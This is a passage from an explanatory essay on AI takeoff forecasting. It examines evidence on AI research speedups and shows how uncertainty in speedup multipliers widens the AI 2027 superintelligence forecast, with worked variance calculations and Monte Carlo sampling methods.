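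The most careful measurements of how much AI speeds up coding come from experiments. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) had 57 experienced open-source developers list the tasks they planned to do, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Ten of the developers had taken part in an earlier study, in which AI made tasks take 19% longer. In the new study, AI cut these developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, it cut the time by 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These reductions correspond to speedups of about 1.2x and 1.04x.

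METR considers both figures likely underestimates. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they held back some tasks that they would have hated to do without AI. The experiment therefore left out many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. METR also had difficulty recording working time for developers who did something else while an AI agent worked.

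Surveys give much higher numbers. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated how much its Mythos Preview model sped up their work, and the geometric mean of their answers was 4x. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked Anthropic to explain what the question was and how long people had spent answering it. METR (2026) had similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, citing the survey's small sample, framing and lack of detailed questions.

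People may also report how much faster AI makes their tasks rather than how much more valuable it makes their work, which is what matters. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked about each separately. The median respondent said AI made tasks three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. The gap can arise because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week without learning much more from the data.

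Even the value estimates may be too high. In METR's first experiment, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points. METR also closely examined seven workers, out of the 349, who reported gains of tenfold or more. It could check the public output of two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

Two other estimates cover more of a researcher's job. Greenblatt put the uplift to all AI research labour at 1.7, according to the AI Futures Project. Kwa inferred from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Every economic model he tried gave that result, provided the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his METR colleagues disagree. Neither estimate measures how much faster research progresses, because adding labour without adding computing power does not speed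 up progress proportionally.

Kokotajlo used evidence like this to estimate coding uplift at about 2 in mid-2026. He expects it to reach about 20 at the Automated Coder (AC) milestone, while the AI Futures Project's full model gives 32. These figures cover only programming, so they are consistent with AI 2027's multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder, which covers research as a whole.

Today's coding uplift mainly affects when takeoff starts. Kokotajlo assumes that the gain above 1 doubles every five months. At that rate, coding uplift would take about 21 months to grow from 2 to 20. It would take 13 months to reach 20 from the staff survey's estimate of 4, and 33 months from the experiment's estimate of 1.2.

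### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The best evidence on a whole company's progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They judged that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the benchmark results behind this estimate. Scores on Anthropic's combined capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and an analysis that included other companies' models gave 1.4.

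METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Anthropic's own estimate of the speedup was similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the speedup below 2x in its public August report, but in a private version gave a central estimate just under 2x and considered a higher figure plausible. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

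These figures describe overall progress, so they must be converted before they can be compared with AI 2027's multipliers. AI 2027 assumes that growth in computing power and better software each supplied half of the earlier pace. On that assumption, if the overall pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI raised the pace from 1 to 1.8. Software's contribution would then have risen from 0.5 to 1.3, which implies a progress multiplier of about 2.6. With the same 80% share, the multiplier is about 1.5 if overall progress is 1.3 times as fast, and 4.2 if it is three times as fast.

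The conversion is rough because METR compared two periods, while the multiplier compares research with and without AI at a single moment. AI already gave some help in the earlier period, and the remaining research problems may have become harder since then. Both would make the true multiplier higher than the calculated one. The true multiplier could also be lower, because the benchmarks consist largely of tasks with clear answers and Anthropic may have improved less at messier work.

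### From today's speedup to tomorrow's

If AI that people still direct speeds up research by a factor of 2 or 3, AI 2027's estimate of 5 for a superhuman coder looks reasonable, and a value below 2 is unlikely. This is much weaker evidence about its estimate of 25 for a superhuman AI researcher, because very different theories of how research works can fit the same present-day speedup.

In one case, computing power never becomes an absolute barrier, and the multiplier is the square root of the increase in research labour. In another, a third of research time is spent waiting for experiments, and more labour cannot shorten the wait.

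| Increase in research labour | Multiplier if labour always helps | Multiplier if a third of the time is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2 | 2 |
| 900 times | 30 | 3 |

Both theories fit a company where AI has quadrupled research labour and doubled the speed of research. Their predicted speedups differ tenfold at 900 times the labour, the equivalent of 30 copies of each researcher working 30 times as fast. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That counts against a speedup ceiling as low as 3, but ceilings of 15 and 50 would be equally hard to detect today.

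The SIAR and ASI multipliers depend on research taste far better than any human's, which nobody has yet observed. Some evidence is arriving about taste at the human level. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary tests by P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts on research problems with checkable answers. Such tests can help show when AI will reach the level of the best researchers, but not how much faster research would go with an AI ten times better. The multipliers of 250 and 2,000 are therefore still extrapolated from a survey of eight people to taste beyond the range of human ability.

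## How much fixing the multiplier narrows the range

The step from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to a superintelligent one (SIAR) would take 2.3 to 380 years if humans did all the research. Dividing by Kokotajlo and Lifland's average multiplier of about 64 gives a range of about two weeks to six years, which looks like a far more confident forecast.

But if the true multipliers are five times lower, which is roughly what the FutureSearch forecasters' numbers implied, the step would take between nine weeks and 30 years. If they are five times higher, it would take between three days and 14 months. A simulation with a fixed multiplier can produce only one of these ranges, so a forecaster who doesn't know which multiplier is right needs to combine all three.

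The multiplier estimates likely contain errors. In 2026, the AI Futures Project said it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already speeding up software research at the start of the AI 2027 story, even though a multiplier for the recent past should be much easier to estimate than one for an AI that doesn't exist yet. Lifland told AXRP that the takeoff forecast is very sensitive to the multipliers and human-only times.

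### The variance rule

Let *T* be calendar time, *H* human-only time and *m* the multiplier. Taking logarithms turns the division T = H / m into a subtraction:

ln T = ln H − ln m

The variance of the result then follows from a standard identity:

Var(ln T) = Var(ln H) + Var(ln m) − 2 Cov(ln H, ln m)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation σ. The covariance is positive if long human-only times tend to go with high multipliers, negative if they tend to go with low ones, and zero if the two are unrelated. When it is zero, the variances add even though ln m is subtracted, because an unknown error in the multiplier can make the answer wrong in either direction.

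People who combine measurements use the same rule. The US standards agency NIST's reference page *Combining uncertainty components* gives a version for quantities that are multiplied or divided, in which the squares of the relative uncertainties add. That version is an approximation that works best when the uncertainties are small, while the version with logarithms is exact for uncertainties of any size. Turning the variance back into percentiles requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution, and the calculations below assume lognormals.

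In an earlier example, dividing a human-only time of two to eight years by a fixed multiplier of 5 gave a calendar time of 0.4 to 1.6 years. If the multiplier instead has an 80% interval of 2.5 to 10, the multiplier and the human-only time each have a σ of 0.54. The σ for calendar time is then the square root of 0.54² + 0.54², or 0.76. The calendar-time interval widens to 0.3 to 2.1 years, and its spread ratio rises from 4 to about 7.

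Dividing the shortest time by the highest multiplier and the longest time by the lowest gives 0.2 to 3.2 years, a spread ratio of 16. This range is too wide to be an 80% interval. It has about a 93% chance of containing the answer, because extreme times and extreme multipliers rarely occur together.

### Which multiplier matters more

In the AI 2027 forecast, the multiplier rises during each step, from *a* at the start to *b* at the end, so each step has two multipliers that could be wrong. Differentiating the earlier formula for calendar time shows how much each one matters:

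weight of b = 1 / ln(b/a) − 1 / (b/a − 1)

weight of a = 1 − weight of b

| Step | Multipliers | Weight of starting multiplier | Weight of ending multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 5 to 25 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| SAR to SIAR | 25 to 250 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| SIAR to ASI | 250 to 2,000 | 0.66 | 0.34 |

The starting multiplier has about two thirds of the weight and the ending one has one third. A weight of 0.63 means raising the starting multiplier by 1% shortens the step by about 0.63%. The full formula gives similar results for larger changes. Doubling the superhuman coder's multiplier from 5 to 10 shortens the first step by 34%, while doubling the SAR's from 25 to 50 shortens it by 21%. The starting multiplier matters more because most of the calendar time passes while the multiplier is still low.

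If the errors in *a* and *b* are independent, each σ is multiplied by its weight before squaring and adding. Some of the uncertainty then cancels, because one multiplier may be too high while the other is too low. If both multipliers are wrong by the same factor, nothing cancels, and because the weights add up to 1, the step becomes longer or shorter by exactly that factor.

### Three worked examples

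The three examples below are approximations based on the published inputs. Kokotajlo and Lifland did not publish these calculations. Each example keeps the original multipliers as medians and assumes for now that the human-only time and the multipliers are unrelated.

**From SC to SAR.** Leaving aside the 15% chance that this step takes no time, the human-only interval is 1.5 to 10 years. The spread ratio is 6.7 and σ is 0.74. For the multipliers, the published 90% intervals are 3.4 to 10 for the superhuman coder (SC) and 8 to 139 for the SAR, using the step-by-step estimate. The calculation goes as follows:

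1. The SC's interval gives a σ of 0.33. Multiplying by its weight of 0.63 gives 0.21.
2. The SAR's interval gives a σ of 0.87. Multiplying by its weight of 0.37 gives 0.32.
3. Together the multipliers contribute √(0.21² + 0.32²), or 0.38.
4. Adding the human-only time gives √(0.74² + 0.38²), or 0.83.

A σ of 0.83 corresponds to a spread ratio of about 8.5, up from 6.7. An interval of 1.8 to 12 months widens to 1.6 to 13 months. With the 15% chance of no delay included, the 10th percentile is zero in both cases, and the 90th rises from 0.93 years to about 1.03.

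This may understate the effect, since Kokotajlo and Lifland said their real uncertainty about the SC was larger than the interval. If that uncertainty were as large as their uncertainty about the SAR, the spread ratio would be about 12.

**From SAR to SIAR.** The SIAR's multiplier is ten times the SAR's and shares its error, so the SAR's full σ of 0.87 applies to this step. The human-only time has a σ of 1.99. Adding the multiplier's uncertainty raises the combined σ to √(1.99² + 0.87²), or 2.17, and the spread ratio from about 165 to 263.

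The lower end of the interval falls from about 13 days to about 10 days, and the upper end rises from about 5.9 years to about 7.5 years. The human-only time for this step is not quite lognormal, but the forecast's own formula for it gives nearly the same interval.

The factor of 10 between the two multipliers is also uncertain, since different survey answers would make it 4 or 25, as the last section showed. Treating 4 to 25 as an 80% interval raises the spread ratio only slightly further, to about 270, because the factor affects just the ending multiplier.

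For the same step, from SAR to SIAR, the FutureSearch forecasters gave a narrower human-only range of 1.75 to 27 years, which has a spread ratio of about 15 and a σ of 1.07. Adding the same multiplier uncertainty as before raises σ to √(1.07² + 0.87²), or 1.38, and the spread ratio to 34. At an average multiplier of 64, this widens the interval from 10 days to 5 months without multiplier uncertainty to about a week to seven and a half months with it.

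### Why the wider input dominates

Independent uncertainties combine by adding their squares, so the σ of calendar time is the square root of the sum of the squared σs of the human-only time and the multiplier. NIST gives the usual name for this method, "root-sum-of-squares".

| Example | σ of human-only time | σ of multiplier | σ of calendar time | Multiplier's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
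| SC to SAR | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 21% |
| SAR to SIAR | 1.99 | 0.87 | 2.17 | 16% |
| SAR to SIAR, narrower range | 1.07 | 0.87 | 1.38 | 40% |

When one leg of a right triangle is much longer than the other, the hypotenuse is only slightly longer than that leg. In the second example, multiplier uncertainty raises σ by only 9%, even though the multiplier could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The spread ratio rises by 59% because it was already so large that a small change in σ has a big effect on it.

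The same multiplier uncertainty more than doubles the spread ratio in the third example. The FutureSearch forecasters were more confident about the human-only time, so fixing the multiplier leaves out a larger share of their uncertainty. Narrowing the human-only estimates without also studying the multipliers will increase that share.

Fixing every input can distort an estimate far more than fixing one. People usually estimate the number of alien civilizations in our galaxy by multiplying a best guess for each of several factors. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that using single numbers implicitly treats every factor as known with certainty.

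A toy example in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" multiplies nine factors to get the chance that a star produces intelligent life. Each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting all nine to the midpoint of 0.1 makes that chance one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have about 100 civilizations on average, and the chance of it having none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. If the nine factors are drawn at random instead, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

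The AI 2027 forecast avoids an error this large because it samples the human-only times, which are its most uncertain inputs. If it had fixed those times and sampled only the multipliers, the spread ratio for SAR to SIAR would have been about 9 instead of 165.

### The effect on the date of superintelligence

Errors in the multipliers for different steps are probably related, since all the multipliers depend on how much researchers can learn from limited computing power. A simple way to model this is to assume every multiplier is wrong by the same unknown factor.

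Forethought's range for the initial speedup, 2 to 32 with every doubling equally likely, suggests how large that factor might be. On a logarithmic scale, this is a flat distribution with a half-width of ln 4. NIST gives the standard deviation of a flat distribution as its half-width divided by √3, so σ is 0.8. If the error is lognormal with this σ, the true multipliers have an 80% chance of being within a factor of 2.8 of the forecast's.

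The published 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027, about three months after the superhuman coder, to after 2100. The median is 13 months after the coder. Below the median, these figures fit a lognormal with a σ of 1.14. Adding the shared error raises σ to 1.40 and moves the 10th percentile from 3 months after the coder to 2.2, or from June to May 2027. The 90th percentile remains after 2100.

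This interval is a poor test of how much multiplier uncertainty matters, because one end is so close to the starting date and the other is off the end of the chart. Fixing the multiplier hardly changes it. The next table uses a more informative measure, the probability of superintelligence within a given time. The figures are rough, recalculated from the published inputs and rounded to the nearest 5%.

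| Time after the superhuman coder | All multipliers 2.8 times lower | Published multipliers | All multipliers 2.8 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% | 50% | 65% |
| 10 years | 70% | 75% | 80% |

The chance that superintelligence arrives within a year depends heavily on the multipliers. Someone who accepts Kokotajlo and Lifland's human-only times but thinks their multipliers are nearly three times too high should put that chance at about one in five rather than one in two.

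Over ten years the multipliers matter much less. Most of the runs that take longer than that need thousands of human-only years or more, and a multiplier 2.8 times higher does not rescue many of them. (Like the original forecast, these figures hold computing power fixed.)

Averaging over the whole range of possible errors brings the one-year figure back to about 47%, close to where it started, because the high and low multipliers largely offset each other. Averaging has a larger proportional effect on the chance of extreme outcomes. On the lognormal fit above, it raises the chance of superintelligence within two months of the superhuman coder from about 5% to 9%. Fixed multipliers are therefore a bigger problem for readers who care most about very fast takeoffs than for those who want to know the most likely year.

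A related model shows that an input's importance can depend on the question. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asked whether AI research could keep accelerating without more computing power or more human researchers. In his model, the acceleration lasts only if both capability (the share of research tasks AI can do) and efficiency (how much research AI produces from a given amount of computing power) improve fast enough, which means each must have a "return" above 1.

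Tadepalli estimated a return of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both returns were high enough for lasting acceleration in 49% of his simulation's runs. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Acceleration lasted in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

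The efficiency return has the narrower of the two intervals, even proportionally, but it matters more because its central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, so a small error can change the answer. The size of each uncertainty determines the width of a range of dates, but the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether superintelligence arrives within a year, also depends on how close the central estimate is to the threshold.

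### Medians, averages and infinite averages

Uncertainty about the multiplier also raises the average length of takeoff, even when it doesn't change the median. A research step that would take humans eight years takes one year with a multiplier of 8. A multiplier of 2 would add three years to that, while a multiplier of 32 would save only nine months.

If the multiplier has Forethought's distribution, the average of 1/m is

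(1/2 − 1/32) / ln 16 = 0.169

compared with 0.125 for a multiplier fixed at 8. The step takes 1.35 years on average, or 35% longer than it does at the median multiplier. The median is still exactly one year, because the multiplier is as likely to be above 8 as below it.

This calculation is the same as the one for a multiplier that rises exponentially from 2 to 32 during a step, except that probability, rather than work, is spread evenly over the doublings of the multiplier.

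The 35% applies directly to Forethought's model, in which doubling the initial speedup halves the duration of the whole software explosion. Forethought samples the speedup independently of its other inputs, so fixing it at the median of 8 would make any average duration in the model too short by the same proportion. Using the average multiplier, about 10.8, would increase the error. Dividing eight years by 10.8 gives 0.74 years, little more than half the true average of 1.35.

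A shared multiplier error leaves the median unchanged only if the distribution is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. The AI 2027 forecast for superintelligence has a much longer tail on the slow side, with many runs bunched just below the median and fewer just above it. The error therefore moves more runs from below the old median to above it than the other way. On a rough recalculation, a σ of 0.8 would move the median about two months later.

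In some models the average is no use. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which improvements to AI arrive faster as AI gets better. An exponent sets the strength of this feedback. If the exponent is above zero, progress is certain to become infinitely fast at some finite time, which represents the explosion in the model, but this never happens if the exponent is zero or below.

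In the version of the model without random variation, the time until the explosion is inversely proportional to the exponent, for a given initial rate of progress. With the values Li and colleagues use as an illustration, an exponent of 0.39 gives about 17 months, 0.039 gives 14 years, and 0.0039 gives 139 years.

Suppose the exponent is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.78. The median wait is then 17 months, but the average wait is infinite, even though the explosion is certain to happen. This is because a wait ten times as long is only a tenth as likely, so each tenfold increase in the wait adds the same amount to the average. Li and colleagues prove that the average is also infinite in their full model whenever the exponent has some chance of being arbitrarily close to zero.

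The AI 2027 forecast has this problem too, for a different reason. The number of jumps in its last step is an exponent with a lognormal distribution, whose tail is too long for the resulting quantity to have a finite average. Dividing by a multiplier, fixed or uncertain, cannot change that. A simulation of 10,000 runs would still produce an average, but the few slowest runs would determine it, and another 10,000 runs could give a very different one. Medians and probabilities are much safer summaries of this forecast.

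### When a fixed multiplier makes the range too wide

The examples so far assume that the human-only time and the multiplier are unrelated. If long human-only times tend to go with high multipliers, so that the hardest versions of a step get the most help from AI, the two partly cancel out and calendar time varies less than either input would suggest.

With enough of this cancellation, fixing the multiplier makes the range too wide instead of too narrow. According to the variance rule, this happens when twice the covariance is greater than the variance of ln m. In terms of the correlation ρ between ln H and ln m, the condition is

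ρ > σ(ln m) / (2 σ(ln H))

The correlation must be more than half the ratio of the multiplier's σ to the human-only time's σ. This threshold falls as the human-only range widens relative to the multiplier's. The table shows the spread ratios for the three examples.

| Example | Fixed multiplier | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | Fixing overstates the range if ρ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 6.7 | 12 | 8.5 | 5.8 | 0.26 |
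| SAR to SIAR | 165 | 560 | 263 | 108 | 0.22 |
| SAR to SIAR, narrower range | 15 | 64 | 34 | 16 | 0.41 |

In the first two examples, a fairly weak positive correlation is enough to reverse the effect. A negative correlation can instead widen the range far more than independent errors do.

The correlation could plausibly be positive or negative. It could be positive because we are uncertain how far apart the milestones are. If a superintelligent AI researcher has to be much better than the best human, people would take longer to build one, but it would speed up research more once it existed.

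Computing power could cause a negative correlation. If progress depends mostly on large experiments, human researchers with a fixed supply of chips would need a long time, and AI researchers using the same chips could not go much faster. A negative correlation could also arise in the first step. If the first superhuman coder is already close to being an SAR, little or no human-only time remains, and the coder's multiplier is higher than 5.

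The FutureSearch forecasts provide a little evidence, because the same three people estimated both the human-only time and the calendar time from SAR to SIAR. Their calendar range of 0.1 to 2.1 years has a spread ratio of 21, compared with 15 for a fixed multiplier and 34 for an independent multiplier as uncertain as the SAR's. A positive correlation of about 0.26 between the human-only time and the multiplier would explain why the ratio is 21 rather than 34. So would an independent multiplier that the forecasters were more confident about, with an 80% interval whose spread ratio is about 4. Two ranges from three people are too little data to tell which explanation is right, but under either one, the forecasters were more uncertain about calendar time than a fixed multiplier would imply.

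## How to sample human-only time and speedup together

The variance rule works well for a single step with lognormal inputs, but a whole takeoff has three steps, a 15% chance that the first takes no time, and an uncertain start date. A Monte Carlo simulation can handle all of these at once.

The standard reference on the method comes from measurement science. *Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM, 2008), written by a joint committee of eight international bodies, supplements the international *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*. The method suits problems where the result is lopsided or the uncertainty is about as large as the estimate, and takeoff forecasts have both features. JCGM divides the work into formulation, propagation and summarizing. In formulation, people choose the inputs, write the formula that links them to the result, and give each input a distribution,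 or a joint distribution if inputs depend on one another. These choices determine the answer, so all the judgement goes into this stage, leaving only calculation for the computer.

### The algorithm

This procedure extends the AI 2027 takeoff simulation to uncertain multipliers and an uncertain start date:

1. Draw a date for the superhuman coder (SC). For a conditional forecast, use the same date in every run.
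2. Draw the human-only time for each step.
3. Draw a progress multiplier for each milestone.
4. Make sure that no multiplier is below 1 and that none is lower than the one before it.
5. Calculate each step's calendar time, T = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a), where *H* is the human-only time and the multiplier rises from *a* to *b*. If *a* and *b* are equal, T = H/a.
6. Add the calendar times to the start date.
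7. Repeat at least 10,000 times. With that many runs, a true probability of 50% will usually come out between 49% and 51%.
8. Sort the dates. Report the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and the share of runs in which superintelligence arrives within fixed periods, such as one year and ten years.

Suppose one run draws a start date of July 2028, 6 human-only years for the first step, 6 for *A* (the time from an AI that matches the median researcher to a superhuman AI researcher, or SAR), and one jump for the last step. AI 2027's formulas turn these draws into human-only times of 6, 25 and 64 years.

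The run first draws an error in the multipliers that all four milestones share. In this run, that error halves the gain above 1, so the SC's multiplier falls from 5 to 3. The run then draws a smaller, separate error for each milestone, which gives final multipliers of 3, 10, 150 and 900.

| | SC to SAR | SAR to SIAR | SIAR to ASI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only years | 6 | 25 | 64 | 95 |
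| Multiplier in this run | 3 to 10 | 10 to 150 | 150 to 900 | |
| Calendar years | 1.16 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 2.2 |
| Calendar years with AI 2027's fixed multipliers | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 1.1 |

Superintelligence arrives in September 2030 in this run. With the fixed multipliers, the same human-only times would have put it in August 2029.

### The floor of 1 and the AI 2027 timelines simulation

The code that Jurkovic and Lifland released with AI 2027 contains two separate simulations. The takeoff simulation uses fixed multipliers. The other, which *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes, estimates when the superhuman coder (SC) will arrive and draws its multipliers at random. Each of its runs gets one multiplier for present-day AI and another for the SC. The simulation measures the remaining work in months of progress at the 2024 pace, and the multiplier rises from the first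 value to the second as that work gets done.

Lifland estimated the SC's multiplier at 8.5, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 40 (a spread ratio of 16). Jurkovic estimated it at 5.5, with an interval of 2 to 20 (a ratio of 10). In the same month, Lifland and Kokotajlo's takeoff forecast used a fixed value of 5 for the same quantity, based on a calculation with a spread ratio of only 2.3, which implies far less uncertainty than Lifland's own interval.

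To keep multipliers above 1, Lifland and Jurkovic draw the gain above 1 and then add the 1 back. For example, Jurkovic thought that AI was making software research 3% to 30% faster, so the code draws a gain of 0.03 to 0.3 from a lognormal. A lognormal fitted directly to multipliers of 1.03 to 1.3 would fall below 1 in about 5% of runs, implying that AI slowed research down. That can happen when people misjudge a tool's benefits, as some of METR's developers found. A slowdown is much less plausible with a superhuman coder, because a company could stop using it.

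The timelines code calculated the multiplier's growth incorrectly. Lifland meant the gain, which is the multiplier minus 1, to rise exponentially. If the multiplier starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5, the gain rises from 0.1 to 7.5, and the multiplier halfway through the work should be 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. The code instead applied the exponential rise to the whole multiplier, which gave √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06.

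*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) explains that the intended speedup curve reflected Lifland's intuition that doubling the percentage speedup is about equally hard at every level, whether from 5% to 10% or from 50% to 100%. That curve stays above 1 when extended into the past, but the coded curve fell below 1 in earlier years. The error came to light when a critic writing as titotal plotted the coded curve. Fixing it delayed the median arrival of the superhuman coder by about nine months.

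A rough calculation gives a similar answer. The simpler of the two timelines models needed about 60 months of progress at the 2024 pace, with half of that pace coming from software and half from computing power. That progress takes about 31 months with the coded curve and about 39 with the intended one.

The takeoff simulation has the same kind of exponential rise, but there the choice hardly matters, because its multipliers start at 5. If the gain rises exponentially instead of the whole multiplier, the calendar time for a step becomes

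T = H × [1 − ln(b/a) / ln((b − 1)/(a − 1))]

This is only 2% longer than the original formula gives for the step from SC to SAR. A forecaster who samples low multipliers for the SC should use the second version, because the two diverge as *a* approaches 1.

### Shared and separate errors

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can do everything a superhuman coder (SC) can, so it should speed up research at least as much. Sampling their speedup multipliers independently can violate this constraint. With the ranges from Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculations, the SAR's multiplier would be lower than the SC's in about 4% of runs. With Lifland's wider range for the SC, it would be lower in more than a fifth of runs.

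Discarding those runs shifts both distributions, because it mainly removes runs with very good coders or weak researchers. A cleaner method is to draw the SC's multiplier first, then draw how many times higher each later multiplier is from distributions that never go below 1.

The result depends heavily on how correlated the errors are. In the next table, the human-only times are fixed at 4, 19 and 80 years, every multiplier has the same uncertainty (σ = 0.8), and only the correlation between the errors changes. The figures are approximate.

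| Errors in the four multipliers | σ of takeoff length | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | 0.80 | 7.8 |
| Mostly shared (σ of 0.7 shared, 0.4 separate) | 0.74 | 6.6 |
| Independent | 0.45 | 3.2 |

If a forecaster draws each multiplier independently by default, the errors partly cancel, and the total loses more than half of its uncertainty.

The errors in AI 2027's multipliers are best modeled as mostly shared, because Kokotajlo and Lifland scaled up the SAR's multiplier to get the two later ones, though they estimated the SC's separately.

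A more careful simulation would draw the quantities behind the multipliers. For example, if a run drew 2 instead of 3.25 for the research-taste ratio, the SIAR's multiplier would fall from 250 to 100. The errors would then be related correctly, with no need to guess a correlation.

### Correlated draws

The AI 2027 takeoff simulation already links the human-only time for its first step to *A*, with a correlation of 0.8. To produce such a link, the computer draws two independent numbers, *z* and *e*, from a bell curve. It uses *z* for the first input and 0.8*z* + 0.6*e* for the second. The 0.6 is √(1 − 0.8²), which gives the second number the same spread as the first. The computer then converts each number to a percentile and takes the value at that percentile of the input's own distribution. Lifland and Jurkovic use this method with a correlation of 0.7 for the skills an AI must gain to become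 a superhuman coder.

The link makes slow runs much slower. If the first step takes 10 human-only years, which is its 90th percentile, the median for *A* rises from 5 years to 18. The next step then has a median of about 190 human-only years, compared with 19 if the two steps were independent. At an average multiplier of 64, that is three calendar years instead of less than four months.

If two inputs are independent, both fall in their slowest fifth in 4% of runs. This rises to about 11% with a correlation of 0.7 and about 13% with 0.8.

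The same method can correlate human-only times with speedup multipliers. The sign of that correlation is unclear, so a forecaster should run the simulation with a negative value, zero and a positive value, and publish all three results. Forecasters who share Lifland's view that an early superhuman coder would make a fast takeoff more likely can also use the method to correlate both quantities with the start date.

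### The shape of each distribution

Two forecasters who agree that a multiplier is probably around 8, and almost certainly between 2 and 32, can still choose different distributions. Forethought's log-uniform distribution makes every doubling within the range equally likely and allows nothing outside it. A lognormal puts more probability near the middle but leaves some beyond both ends of the range. A triangular distribution rises linearly from the lowest value to the most likely one, then falls linearly to the highest.

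| Distribution | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of a value outside 2 to 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 2 to 32 | 2.6 | 8 | 24 | 0% |
| Lognormal with the same 10th and 90th percentiles | 2.6 | 8 | 24 | 11% |
| Triangular, 2 to 32, peak at 8 | 6.2 | 13 | 24 | 0% |

For an 80% interval, the first two distributions are interchangeable, but they differ in the extremes, which matters when estimating the probability of a takeoff lasting only weeks. The triangular distribution gives quite a different forecast, because on an ordinary scale most of the range from 2 to 32 lies above 8. Its median is 13 and its spread ratio is 3.8 instead of 9. Triangular distributions are easy to explain and work well for quantities like percentages, but for a multiplier, the triangular distribution should be applied to the logarithm.

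### When methods disagree

Kokotajlo and Lifland's list of effects gave an SAR multiplier of 417, while their other two methods gave about 25. They dropped the 417 for good reason, but someone who gives it a 10% chance of being right can include it in two ways.

One way to combine the estimates is to average them. A geometric average with 10% of the weight on 417 is 33, a number that none of the methods produced, and averaging adds no uncertainty. The other way is to use a **mixture**, in which each run picks a method, choosing the list of effects 10% of the time, and then draws a multiplier from that method's range. The median rises only from 25 to 28, but the 90th percentile rises from 76 to about 165. The mixture preserves the disagreement between the methods, so the multiplier is probably near 25 but might be far higher. If a run picks the list of effects for the SAR, it should use the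 same method for the SC, or the errors will partly cancel.

Mixtures are already common in these forecasts. In the timelines simulation, Lifland gave a 45% chance that the length of tasks AI can do grows exponentially, 45% that it grows faster than that, and 10% that it grows more slowly. Each run follows one of the three. In 2026, each forecaster at the AI Futures Project assigned weights to three ways of predicting the Automated Coder, and their model combined the results.

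### Runs that never arrive

In some simulations, though not AI 2027's, software can reach its limits before AI reaches the next milestone, so some runs have no arrival date. These runs belong in the results, at the end of the list when runs are sorted by arrival date. If 20% of runs never reach superintelligence, the overall median is the date by which 62.5% of the remaining runs have reached it, and the 90th percentile is "never". Leaving these runs out would make the forecast earlier and narrower, and turn it into a forecast of when superintelligence arrives, assuming it does.

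An average can't be calculated if even one run has no date. JCGM notes that some distributions have no average, but that an interval with a stated probability always exists. It describes one interval that leaves equal probability on each side, as the 10th-to-90th-percentile range does, and another that is the shortest containing the required probability. If the forecast has a long tail of late dates, the shortest interval starts and ends earlier, so a forecaster should state which kind she is using.

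### Finding out which inputs matter

The simplest sensitivity test changes one part of the model, reruns the simulation and compares the results. In May 2025, Lifland published tests of seven changes to the timelines model, with 5,000 runs for each. A better treatment of diminishing returns had the largest effect, delaying the median arrival of the superhuman coder by 13 months in one version of the model and 8 months in the other. Treating the share of progress that comes from software as uncertain instead of fixed delayed the medians by 3 and 2 months, so sampling an input can shift the centre of a forecast as well as widen it.

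Lifland warned that these effects were not precise to within a month or two, and several of them were only one month. Using the same random numbers before and after each change would remove much of this noise, because each pair of runs would then differ only in the change being tested. The separate effects also did not add up to the total. In the first version, they summed to 21 months, but making all the changes together moved the median by 18 months.

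One-at-a-time tests can miss inputs that matter only in combination. Splitting the variance gives a fuller picture:

1. Sort the runs by one input, such as the SAR's multiplier, and divide them into 20 equal groups.
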